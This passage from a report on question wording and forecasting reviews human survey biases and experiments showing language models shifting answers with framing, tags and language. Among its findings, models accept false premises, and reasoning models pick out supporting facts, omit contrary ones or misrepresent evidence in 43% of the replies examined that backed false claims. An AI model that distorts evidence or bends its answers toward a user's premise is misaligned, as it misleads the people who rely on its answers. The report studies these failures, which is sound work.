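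Hill and Roberts propose a correction based on the same idea. Let Y be the share of people who really hold a belief and δ the shift caused by acquiescence. The original wording measures Y + δ, and the reversed wording, once recoded, measures Y − δ. The average of the two is Y, and half their difference is δ. For the crime question, this gives (59.6 + 43.2)/2 = 51.4% who blame individuals, with a δ of 8.2 points. The same arithmetic works on a pair of forecasts. In the earlier pair about control of Velmar, 0.42 and 0.66, the reversed answer implies 1 − 0.66 = 0.34, so the corrected forecast is 0.38 and δ is 0.04, half the complement gap.

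The correction assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both directions, which Hill and Roberts say they have not tested. If only one wording is slanted, as "forbid" may be, averaging the two wordings removes only half the error. Researchers now apply the method to language models too, but the bias there may not be toward agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned toward "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

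### The invasion of Poland that made a rupture more likely

Forecasts have to obey rules that opinions don't, such as that an event can't be less probable than a narrower event contained in it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, followed this rule. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave the probability that in 1983 the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

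The average forecast was higher for an invasion and a break in relations together than for a break in relations alone, even though the combination can't be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the two governments a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Both averages were below 1%, so the error would hardly have affected anyone's Brier score. But for a rare and disastrous event, an error of a fraction of a percentage point can multiply the estimated risk several times.

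Each group saw only one question, so no forecaster had to contradict themselves. People who ask about real wars usually see only one version too. "Will the army cut the last road and take Velmar by 30 June?" describes one way the city could fall, and someone who never asks the shorter question, "Will the army take Velmar by 30 June?", has no second answer to compare with the first.

### Support theory

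In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges hypothesis A against its alternative B, the probability is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose A is a description that covers two cases which exclude each other, A₁ and A₂. The theory says that listing the cases can add support, and that judging them separately can add more:

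s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the cases is called unpacking. It can bring to mind possibilities that the general description left out, or make them more vivid.

For Velmar, suppose "the army controls the city" has a support of 2 and "the army does not control the city" has a support of 3. The forecast is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. If the question instead reads "Will the army control the city, whether by assault, surrender or a negotiated withdrawal?" and naming the three routes raises the support to 2.7, the forecast rises to 2.7/(2.7 + 3), or 0.47. An asker who hopes that the city holds can instead unpack the other side by listing a relief column, a ceasefire and an exhausted army. If that raises the support for "does not control" from 3 to 4, the forecast drops to 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. The two reworded questions produce forecasts 0.14 apart, although neither contains a false statement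 or changes the resolution criteria.

Asking about each route separately can inflate the total further. If the three routes have supports of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and their alternatives ("not by assault", and so on) have supports of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4, the forecasts are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. These add up to 0.54, although the forecast for the city falling at all was 0.40.

Tetlock found this kind of inflation among experts on real politics. When he had them work through branching scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, they assigned more probability as they considered more branches, until the totals for mutually exclusive outcomes passed 1. The experts most open to alternative possibilities exceeded 1 by the most, though they were usually the better forecasters. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2005 that people estimated a higher risk of a terrorist attack when he broke the attack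 down into subtypes. Forecasters are commonly advised to think through scenarios, and these results suggest also comparing the total with a single forecast for the whole event.

### Can noise explain the same errors?

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but apply them to a noisy memory. In their model, someone estimates the probability of an event by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. Each episode carries a mark of 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the person misreads any mark with a small probability d. If the true share of episodes with the event is P, the person correctly counts P(1 − d) of them and mistakenly adds (1 − P)d. The average estimate is therefore

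P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

When P is 0.5, the errors cancel. The average estimate is too high below 0.5 and too low above it, which matches people's well-documented reluctance to give extreme probabilities. A zero is as likely to be misread as a one, but a rare event has far more zeros, so the noise systematically raises its estimate.

The model also explains why the parts add up to more than the whole. Each separate estimate includes its own d, so the estimates for n exclusive parts exceed the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d. If d is 0.05 and the true probabilities of the army taking Velmar by assault, surrender and withdrawal are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the average estimates are 0.23, 0.158 and 0.122. These add up to 0.51, while the estimate for the city falling by any route is 0.41. The model produces this excess of 0.10, or 2d, even if people don't find the unpacked versions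 more vivid.

The model predicts that average estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 1. For example, true probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 give average estimates of 0.41 and 0.59. Studies of probability judgment have found this in people as well. Support theory's formula gives the same result, but Costello and Watts object that it takes this as an extra assumption instead of explaining it. The probability questions in Hill and Roberts's surveys don't easily fit either theory, because acquiescence should push the sum above 1. Their results may differ from those of the other studies because the surveys used unfamiliar facts and online samples of uneven quality. If the average complement gap over many questions stays well away from zero, symmetric noise of this kind can't be the cause.

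Costello and Watts tested their account with combinations of estimates in which the noise should cancel. Take two events, the army controlling Velmar (A) and the two sides signing a ceasefire (B). Probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If the true values are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the average noisy estimates are 0.41, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.59. All four estimates are wrong, but their combination is still exactly zero. In two experiments, the combination of people's average answers was very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. Other combinations should leave exactly one d uncancelled, and the leftover bias in these was about the same size each time. This pattern is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb unrelated to probability.

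But noise alone doesn't explain the Istanbul result, which needs another cause, such as the influence of a causal story. The model can produce a conjunction fallacy in one person, because that person's two readings of memory vary separately. As long as d is below one half, however, the average estimate rises with the true probability, so the model can't give a whole group a higher average for an invasion and a rupture than for a rupture alone.

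A single question that lists the routes also distinguishes the two theories. The list covers the same episodes as "the army controls Velmar", so the noise model predicts no change in the average estimate, while support theory allows a rise. If the error comes from estimating each route separately, the forecaster should estimate the whole event directly, but if it comes from the listing itself, the asker should leave the list out.

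### Which wording gives the right answer?

A split-ballot experiment measures the average difference between groups. A 16-point gap could mean that the wording changed 16% of the answers in one direction, or that it changed 30% one way and 14% the other. Each respondent saw only one version, so the data can't show whose answer changed.

Analysts often hope that wording shifts everyone's answers by a similar amount, which would leave comparisons between groups intact. Kalton and Schuman conclude that this is often reasonable but not always. In the crime experiment, the wording also changed the relationship between people's answers and their education. Similarly, slanted wording that moved every forecast equally would leave the ranking of risks unchanged, but an equal shift can't be assumed.

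The gap also doesn't show which wording is better. Kalton and Schuman point out that an opinion has no true value outside the respondent's answers, so researchers can only check whether two wordings agree. There is no independent way to tell whether 59.6% or 43.2% is closer to what Americans really thought about crime, and the corrected figure of 51.4% rests on an assumption. Answers to factual questions can, in principle, be checked. In one study, interviewers asked whether the family's income was above a series of thresholds. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of respondents reported at least $15,000, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and worked down. Pay records could show which version was more accurate.

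Forecasts resemble factual questions in this respect, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Researchers can pose many questions in two wordings, wait, and see which wording gets the lower Brier score. However, a wording that shifts a forecast from a correct 0.40 to 0.50 worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while the difference between the two wordings' scores on any single question varies with the outcome, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Researchers would need about 400 independent questions before a difference of 0.01 reached twice its standard error. Few wars provide that many, and questions about the same war rarely have independent outcomes.

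## Survey-style wording experiments on language models

In a split-ballot experiment, each person sees only one wording, because they would remember the first when answering the second. A language model has no such memory if every question starts a new conversation, so researchers can give the same model both wordings repeatedly and see whether its answer changes. The experiments in this section measured classifications, opinions, everyday recommendations and risky choices, but none asked for the probability of a future event.

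### Do models lean toward "yes" or "no"?

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first test of acquiescence in models. It adapted 176 survey questions for models of the Llama 2 generation and found no consistent pattern. The wording may partly explain this, because the adapted questions began with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" or "no" to a negative question can be ambiguous.

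Braun ran a much larger test on five models, the newest of them a version of Mistral Small from January 2025. The material was legal text, and a typical task was to decide whether a contract clause was valid or void. Each question came in five phrasings:

- a neutral choice between "valid" and "void"
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
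- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models gave answers equivalent to the second option more often when a plain yes/no question replaced the neutral choice. These answers rose by 31% in Llama 3.3 70B, by 203% in Mistral Small, and by amounts in between in the other three. This is the opposite of what acquiescence would produce, since an acquiescent model would pick the first option more often once it could do so by saying "yes".

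Braun also reports that "no" became more common in four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. The conclusion that models lean toward the word itself rests on this result, but the comparison behind it is odd. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of second-option answers to the neutral question, although "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to the first option. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a different result. The shares below are calculated from Braun's English counts.

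| Model | Second option, neutral choice | "No" to the plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Complement gap, last two columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 41.0% | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small | 20.3% | 61.5% | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 29.3% | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
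| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

In four models, the "yes" shares for the two opposite questions add up to 120% or more, which looks like acquiescence. The same data show a lean toward "no" when compared with the neutral choice, but toward "yes" when the two opposite questions are paired.

The neutral choice may be partly responsible because it always listed the options in the same order. A model that favors the first option listed would have picked it too often there and less often in every other phrasing. Braun also never asked the reverse question ("Is this clause void?"), so the design can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree.

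The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, but each language was used in only one of the nine tasks, so a difference between languages could just as well be a difference between tasks.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on questions worded much like the tagged question about Velmar ("The Eastern army will control Velmar on 30 June 2027, right?"). The questions covered 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, from naming a cat to renting or buying a home. A typical prompt said that the user was choosing a name and asked "Is Luna the better choice?" Two other versions stated "Luna is the better choice" and ended in either "right?" or "maybe?". The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Parikh tested both options of every decision, so any bias a model has toward one option cancels out.

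Parikh also varied the underlying question. One wording mentioned only the option being tested, another named both options, and a third asked whether the user should go with the tested option.

| Wording | Agreement with neutral question | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One option named | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with…?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

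The most robust result is that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, by 21 to 30 points depending on the wording. Some of this gap arises because a model can read "maybe?" as asking whether Luna *might* be better, which can be true of both names. But the gap was still 20.6 points in the third wording, where this reading is less plausible. When both options are named, at most one can be the better choice, so a consistent model should agree no more than half the time, but the average under "maybe?" was 59%.

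It is harder to tell whether "right?" itself raises or lowers agreement. Its average effect was −7.1 points in the first wording, −1.4 in the second and −17.0 in the third, but these comparisons used nearly the same tag with different neutral questions. Within a model, a wording that raised agreement with the neutral question by 10 points raised agreement under "right?" by only about 6, which made the tag's apparent effect about 4 points more negative. Premise shifts in forecasts have the same weakness, because they are measured against a neutral forecast that also depends on its wording. Testing two or three neutral versions would show how much the measured shift depends on that wording.

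In the first wording, the confident tag makes newer models agree less and older ones agree more. The effect runs from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed from positive to negative in every one of the six model families except DeepSeek, though not steadily. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, which suggests it came partly from a tendency to answer "yes". The newer models still agreed less when the tag was added.

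That resistance probably doesn't reflect good judgement. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The tag and the plain statement give about the same evidence of what the user wants, so a model that discounted the user's wishes would have treated them alike. Parikh thinks the newer models react to how the sentence is constructed.

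Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, seems to produce at least the gap between "maybe?" and "right?". Parikh tested four openly published models at different stages of training and found no gap before post-training and a gap of 10 to 28 points after it.

These results all concern agreement on low-stakes matters of preference. The scoring also couldn't separate disagreement from a refusal to choose, since either could produce a "no".

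### Balanced keying on US-China disputes

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to contested geopolitics. It applied balanced keying to seven topics: Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, the Belt and Road Initiative, semiconductors, and the role of the dollar. Five of the models came from Chinese companies, five from American companies, and one from the French company Mistral.

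Each topic has one statement and its reverse. For Taiwan, the statement is that a formal US commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reverse swaps only "preserve" and "undermine". Every model answered both versions 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, with small random changes to the surrounding instructions. That makes 11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64 = 19,712 responses.

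The models chose from four answers, scored from +2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". Refusals and neutral replies scored 0. Guey and colleagues then reversed the sign of some scores so that positive meant pro-US and negative meant pro-China. For example, agreeing that a US commitment would preserve stability counts as +1, while agreeing that it would undermine stability counts as −1.

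Two numbers summarise each model. Net bias is the average of the scores on the original and reversed statements, and swing is half the difference between them, ignoring the sign. On a single topic they work like this:

| Invented model | Answer to statement | Answer to reverse | Scores after keying | Net bias | Swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with everything | +1 | +1 | +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
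| Holds a pro-US view | +1 | −1 | +1 and +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Some of each (averages) | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 and −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

Mistral Small agreed with statements more than any other model, by an average of +1.22 on the scale from −2 to +2. An audit that used only one version of each statement could have reported almost any political leaning for it, depending on the version. Mistral Small's net bias was +0.045, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.87). Qwen 3.6 Plus had the same swing as Mistral, 0.22, but its net bias was −0.73 (p = 0.003), so it still leaned pro-China after the keying had cancelled out its tendency to agree. DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax models also had clear pro-China leans. The American models' net biases ranged from −0.28 to +0.52.

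As in surveys of people, the tendency to agree cancels out only if it is equally strong in both directions. A model that tended to agree only with statements favouring one side would produce the same results as a model with a settled position, as Guey and colleagues acknowledge. The study also uses only one pair of statements per topic. The 64 repetitions make each answer precise, but they can't show whether a different statement about Taiwan would have given the same result.

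### How agreement disappears from an average

Across all the responses, whether a model saw the original or the reversed statement explained only 0.13% of the variation in scores. The scoring cancels out agreement before this percentage is calculated, so the low figure doesn't prove that the models hardly acquiesced.

A model that answers "agree" to every statement would show almost no difference in average score between the original and reversed versions. Agreeing with the original statement is pro-US on four of the seven topics and pro-China on the other three, so the model would average (4 − 3)/7, or +0.14, on the original statements and −0.14 on the reversed ones. Pooling the models hides more of this tendency to agree, because some models say "no" too readily. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged −0.69 on raw agreement, which offsets part of Mistral's +1.22.

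The same arithmetic affects swing. The model that agrees with everything has a swing of 1 on each topic, but only 0.14 when the scores are averaged over topics first. The published figures must come from the second method, because averaging the swings of individual topics could not have given Mistral a value below its raw agreement of 1.22. So although Mistral and Qwen both have a swing of 0.22, they may not be equally agreeable. This doesn't affect the finding that only Qwen leans toward China, because agreement cancels out within each pair of statements when net bias is calculated.

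A more direct sign of acquiescence is how often a model changed its answer when the statement was reversed. Six models did so 77% to 93% of the time, but Mistral, Qwen, GLM, Gemini and GPT-4o mini did so only 29% to 50% of the time. For forecasts, the equivalent precaution is to report the complement gap for each question and model before averaging, because a model whose probabilities are 0.10 too high on half of the questions and 0.10 too low on the rest has an average gap of zero.

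### The same statement in Mandarin

All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was −0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2, and the smallest was −0.49. Guey and colleagues then asked the same questions in Portuguese to test whether any language other than English would produce the shift. The Portuguese shift averaged −0.12 and appeared in only eight models, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin. A greater tendency to agree in Mandarin can't explain the effect either, because the keying cancels it out.

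For some models, the language of the question affected the answers more than any other feature of it. On Xinjiang, Qwen averaged 0.01 in English, which is almost neutral, and −1.98 in Mandarin, which is nearly the end of the scale. Qwen's lean relative to Mistral comes largely from its Mandarin answers. On Taiwan, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 were more pro-US in Mandarin.

Guey and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because models from every country shifted and Chinese-language text includes a lot of state-influenced material. They didn't vary the training data, so this remains a plausible guess. Two people who ask about the same dispute in different languages can get different opinions, even if neither uses slanted wording.

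### Gains, losses and advice

Other experiments present the same odds as a possible gain or a possible loss. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) had five models respond to invented crises by choosing between three options with the same expected value but different risks. In a maritime crisis, the models chose the safe option, negotiation, 55% of the time when the scenario emphasised gains and 24% when it emphasised losses. In a border dispute, the figures were 68% and 25%. In a trade route dispute, the models negotiated slightly less often in the gain version, 82% of the time compared with 88%. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because Payne's two versions can describe different situations. In a sports scenario from the same study, the team is level in the gain version but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version, when it makes sense to take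 a risk.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, changed only how the prompt stated the probability, for example as an 80% chance of success (gain wording) or a 20% chance of not succeeding (loss wording). Seven models gave advice on 240 medical, financial, career and legal decisions. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of cases, much more often than when a smaller test repeated the same prompt. But only 0.63% were reversals between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. In a follow-up test on three models, restating every probability in one standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

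Reasoning before answering may make models less sensitive to wording, but the evidence conflicts. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain-loss wording. But Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5 change its recommendation in 33.4% of cases, and Payne found clear effects in OpenAI's o3 reasoning model.

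These experiments test a model's choices rather than its beliefs, because the prompt states the probability and leaves the model nothing to estimate. A change in its advice therefore shows a change in how it treats a known risk. The closest measure of belief is a risk rating from 1 to 5 that Zhang and colleagues also collected, which was 0.285 higher with the loss wording. A model could give the same probability that a border dispute will turn violent under both wordings and still recommend different responses.

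### Why the direction keeps changing

On the same statements, Mistral answers "yes" too often and Gemini answers "no" too often. The models in Braun's study lean toward "yes" in some comparisons and "no" in others. Several biases acting at once could explain much of this disagreement, since a single yes/no question measures only their combined effect.

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" may favor the word "yes", the answer printed first, or the affirmative verdict itself. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these three tendencies with 1.35 million trials on ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. Huang swapped "approve" and "oppose", reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in another set of trials replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. Each tendency gets a score between −1 and +1.

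Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias on the ordinary test, −0.91. It would answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. About −0.70 of this bias came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the answer printed last. Its preference for either verdict was close to zero, so it had no general tendency to reject things. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting, by contrast, had almost no bias on the ordinary test (−0.08) but favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 once letters replaced the words. This is the closest thing in these data to what survey researchers call acquiescence, and a standard reversed-question check would have missed it.

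More reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove all of them. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its score on the ordinary test barely changed. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently less biased.

Bias depends on the task as well as the model. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer a yes/no question. Providing relevant background and offering an "I don't know" option generally reduced this tendency. Written reasoning tended to increase it, whereas Huang found that reasoning reduced bias in the models with the largest biases, so reasoning is not a reliable general remedy.

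The answer format can change the result even if the question stays the same. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge the sentiment of texts either on a continuous scale or by choosing between two answers. The forced choice made them more negative than human judges, and a yes/no version produced a separate bias toward "no". A model's yes/no answer can therefore differ from the one its rating would imply.

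### What an opinion item reveals about a probability

A small change in a model's probability estimate can cause a large change in its yes/no answers. Suppose a model's internal estimate that Velmar will fall is 0.52 with one wording and 0.48 with another. If it answers "yes" whenever the estimate is above 0.5, the rewording changes all its answers, although the estimate moved by only 0.04. On a different question, rewording might lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.75 without changing any answers.

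Huang's data follow this pattern, and the paper describes it with a formula. Let θ be the model's position on a dilemma, from −1 to +1, as measured by ratings. Let m be the push from the wording and s the width of the zone in which the model hesitates. The probability that the model endorses the action is then

σ((θ + m)/s) with one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) with the other,

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.1, a model with no preference (θ = 0) endorses the action 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. At θ = 0.5 the figures are 99.8% and 98.2%. The push is the same size in both cases, but the gap is 46 points in the first and less than 2 in the second. Parikh's 27-point gap between two tags on cat names therefore can't be converted into an expected shift for a forecast, and a model that looks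 immune on one-sided questions may still be easy to push on close ones.

Huang's results give some reason to think that numerical answers are steadier than yes/no answers. When the models rated the same dilemmas on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, equivalent versions of the question differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1, far less than the largest yes/no biases. Forecasts are also numbers, so they may avoid the biases caused by particular words and by the order in which answers appear. They may still be biased toward the proposition in the question, since someone has to decide whether to ask about the city falling or holding. People, at least, still tended to acquiesce when they gave probabilities.

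A political lean is an even weaker guide to a forecast. Guey and colleagues measured whether models rate a US commitment as doing more good than harm. A model with a pro-US position could assign a high probability to a blockade of Taiwan because it treats China's intentions as hostile, or a low one because it treats American deterrence as effective. A score of +0.5 is compatible with either forecast, and two models with opposite scores could give the same probability.

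Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on framing. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on questions in law, medicine and finance that have correct answers, and found that a model with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across differently framed versions of the same question. In geopolitical forecasting, a model can score well by predicting that little will change, so a tendency to answer "no" can be mistaken for knowledge when the questions are about cities falling and governments collapsing. Asking each question in reverse as well would expose this tendency, because the complement gap would be negative.

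## Premises and figures built into the question

Most wordings tested on models so far added little or no information about the world, but people who ask about wars often add a claim, such as that a defence is collapsing or that a general puts the chance of defeat at 80%. The experiments in this section measured whether models challenge false claims, whether they correctly answer questions with known answers, and how much a number in the prompt shifts an estimate. None of the experiments asked models to forecast real events.

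### How a question takes something for granted

A presupposition is a premise that the wording treats as already agreed. Certain words and constructions, which linguists call triggers, bring one in.

| Trigger | Question | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "again" | Will the Eastern army break the ceasefire again by 30 June? | It has broken the ceasefire before |
| "stop" | Will the army stop shelling Velmar's hospital by 30 June? | It is shelling the hospital now |
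| "realise" | Will the government realise by 30 June that the war is lost? | The war is lost |
| A possessive | Will the army's foreign backers send more shells by 30 June? | The army has foreign backers |
| "when" | When the city falls, will the army let civilians leave? | The city will fall |

Presuppositions usually survive when a sentence becomes negative or turns into a question, which linguists call projection. "The army stopped shelling the hospital", "The army didn't stop shelling the hospital" and "Did the army stop shelling the hospital?" all imply that the army shelled the hospital. A plain "yes" or "no" therefore leaves the premise unchallenged, and so does a probability. A forecast of 0.20 that the army will stop seems to put the chance of continued shelling at 0.80, even if the army has never fired at the hospital.

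Listeners often adjust their beliefs to fit what a speaker takes for granted, a habit called accommodation. Someone who hears a colleague mention taking "my dog" to the vet assumes that the colleague has a dog, but might question a less plausible pet, such as a penguin. Accommodation saves time in conversation but lets false claims through. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, cite experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and less critically, and often found it more persuasive than a direct assertion.

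### False premises about German politics

Sieker and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 1,104 German prompts with 23 different presupposition triggers. Every prompt contained the false premise that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing a magic show. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84% of its replies, Llama in 16% and Mistral in 2%.

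The plausibility of the premise mattered more than the trigger. GPT-4o accepted 18% of premises about ordinary conference activities such as speeches, but 2% of those about unlikely ones such as karaoke. It also rejected fewer premises when the two parties were politically close. False premises about wars tend to sound plausible, so the 84% figure is probably too high for them.

A companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), used less absurd falsehoods. It reversed positions that German parties had stated before the 2024 European election. A typical question asked whether voters had discovered that a party supported a policy it actually opposed. GPT-4o rejected only 38% of these premises and accepted 41%. Its other replies were too vague to classify.

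Ignorance explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked about each position directly, six times. On positions where GPT-4o got at most one of the six answers right, it accepted the false premise in all three of its replies to 85% of the loaded questions. On positions where it got all six right, it rejected the premise in all three replies to only 53% of them.

Answers to the direct questions also show a tendency to agree. GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". If every wrong answer was a plain "yes" or "no", GPT-4o said "yes" to 89.5% of the true statements and 36.4% of their reversals, a complement gap of 0.895 + 0.364 − 1, or about +0.26. The same calculation gives +0.37 for Mistral and +0.03 for Llama. On Braun's legal questions, GPT-4o's gap was −0.02, so the tendency depends on the task.

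Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Mistral imitate people, who avoid contradicting each other to save face. A preference for "yes" could explain the models' answers to direct questions equally well, but not their answers to loaded questions, where the model has to point out the false premise unprompted.

### Reasoning models and stronger wording

All three of those models are from 2024, and none reasons at length before answering. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six newer models with reasoning switched on and off, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged.

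The researchers phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. The table shows how often three of the models, with reasoning turned on, challenged false claims.

| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Says the asker has heard it, and asks for more | 79% | 71% | 69% |
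| Calls it widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| Mentions credible sources, and asks for an article confirming it | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 59% | 63% | 30% |

With the last wording, the six reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Presupposition doesn't explain all of that, because the models left 15% to 21% unchallenged even with the neutral question. The last two wordings also give the model a writing task, and a model may write a one-sided article because the user asked for one. The second and third wordings are closer to what someone might put in a forecasting question. The share of false claims that the reasoning models challenged was 5 to 10 percentage points lower with the second wording than with the neutral question, and 8 to 15 points lower with the third.

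Stronger wording also made the models agree more with true claims. When the wording changed from neutral to "widely accepted", GPT-OSS 20B's rate of challenging false claims fell by 15 points and its rate of confirming true ones rose by 14. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Overall accuracy on a benchmark that mixes true and false premises can therefore hide a large shift toward agreeing with whatever the asker assumes.

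Reasoning can also lead a model to support the premise. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported false claims, and the reasoning behind them. In 43% of the replies, the model had picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. If a model reasons the same way about the premise "now that Velmar's defence is collapsing", it will write a longer and more persuasive case for a forecast that is still too high. The tests ended in January 2026, and current models may challenge more premises.

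Making a model challenge more premises can also introduce errors. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, a 2026 paper, reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general. A forecaster that disputes a true report about a supply road also ends up with the wrong probability.

### A wrong answer, a misleading premise, or both

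A slanted question can suggest an answer, supply a reason for it, or do both. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with the FramingQA benchmark, which has 54,094 slanted questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions without written reasoning.

In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. The question can suggest "consumer" by naming it ("Is this a consumer question?") or by including a premise that points to it, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the closed shop. The fully slanted version does both.

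| Multiple-choice question | Accuracy across the nine models |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | 55–62% |
| Names the correct answer | 67–90% |
| Names a wrong answer | 28–61% |
| Names a wrong answer and gives a premise for it | 35–59% |

Naming a wrong answer caused most of the drop in accuracy. Adding a premise supporting that answer did not lower accuracy further in eight of the nine models, and accuracy rose by up to 8 points.

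Kim and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that models cope well with a misleading premise when the question doesn't name a wrong answer. Accuracy in that condition was 67% to 85%, well above the neutral score, but a misleading premise shouldn't make a model more accurate. The paper's yes/no example of the condition still names the correct category. If the multiple-choice questions did the same, that would explain the high scores, and the effect of a premise alone would remain unknown.

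Naming an answer in the question affected larger models less. Llama 3.1 8B was 50 points more accurate when the named answer was correct than when it was wrong, but for the 70B version the difference was only 6 points. In the Gemma 3 family, the difference fell from 60 points at 4 billion parameters to 43 at 12 billion and 34 at 27 billion.

The benchmark also reports strict accuracy, which credits a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly. Strict accuracy was between 1% and 35% on multiple-choice questions and 0% for every model on yes/no questions. High strict accuracy is hard to achieve on yes/no questions because each case has about 63 versions, so a model that got 98% of them right, with independent errors, would pass only 28% of cases. Some versions are also ambiguous, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean that it is a courts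 question or that it isn't. But the models' average accuracy on yes/no questions was also low, at 52% to 61%, when guessing would give about 50%.

Naming an answer in the question probably harms forecasts too, though the size of the effect may differ. Even the neutral question about Velmar names one outcome. A forecasting question closest to FramingQA's neutral question would list the possible outcomes and ask for the probability of each.

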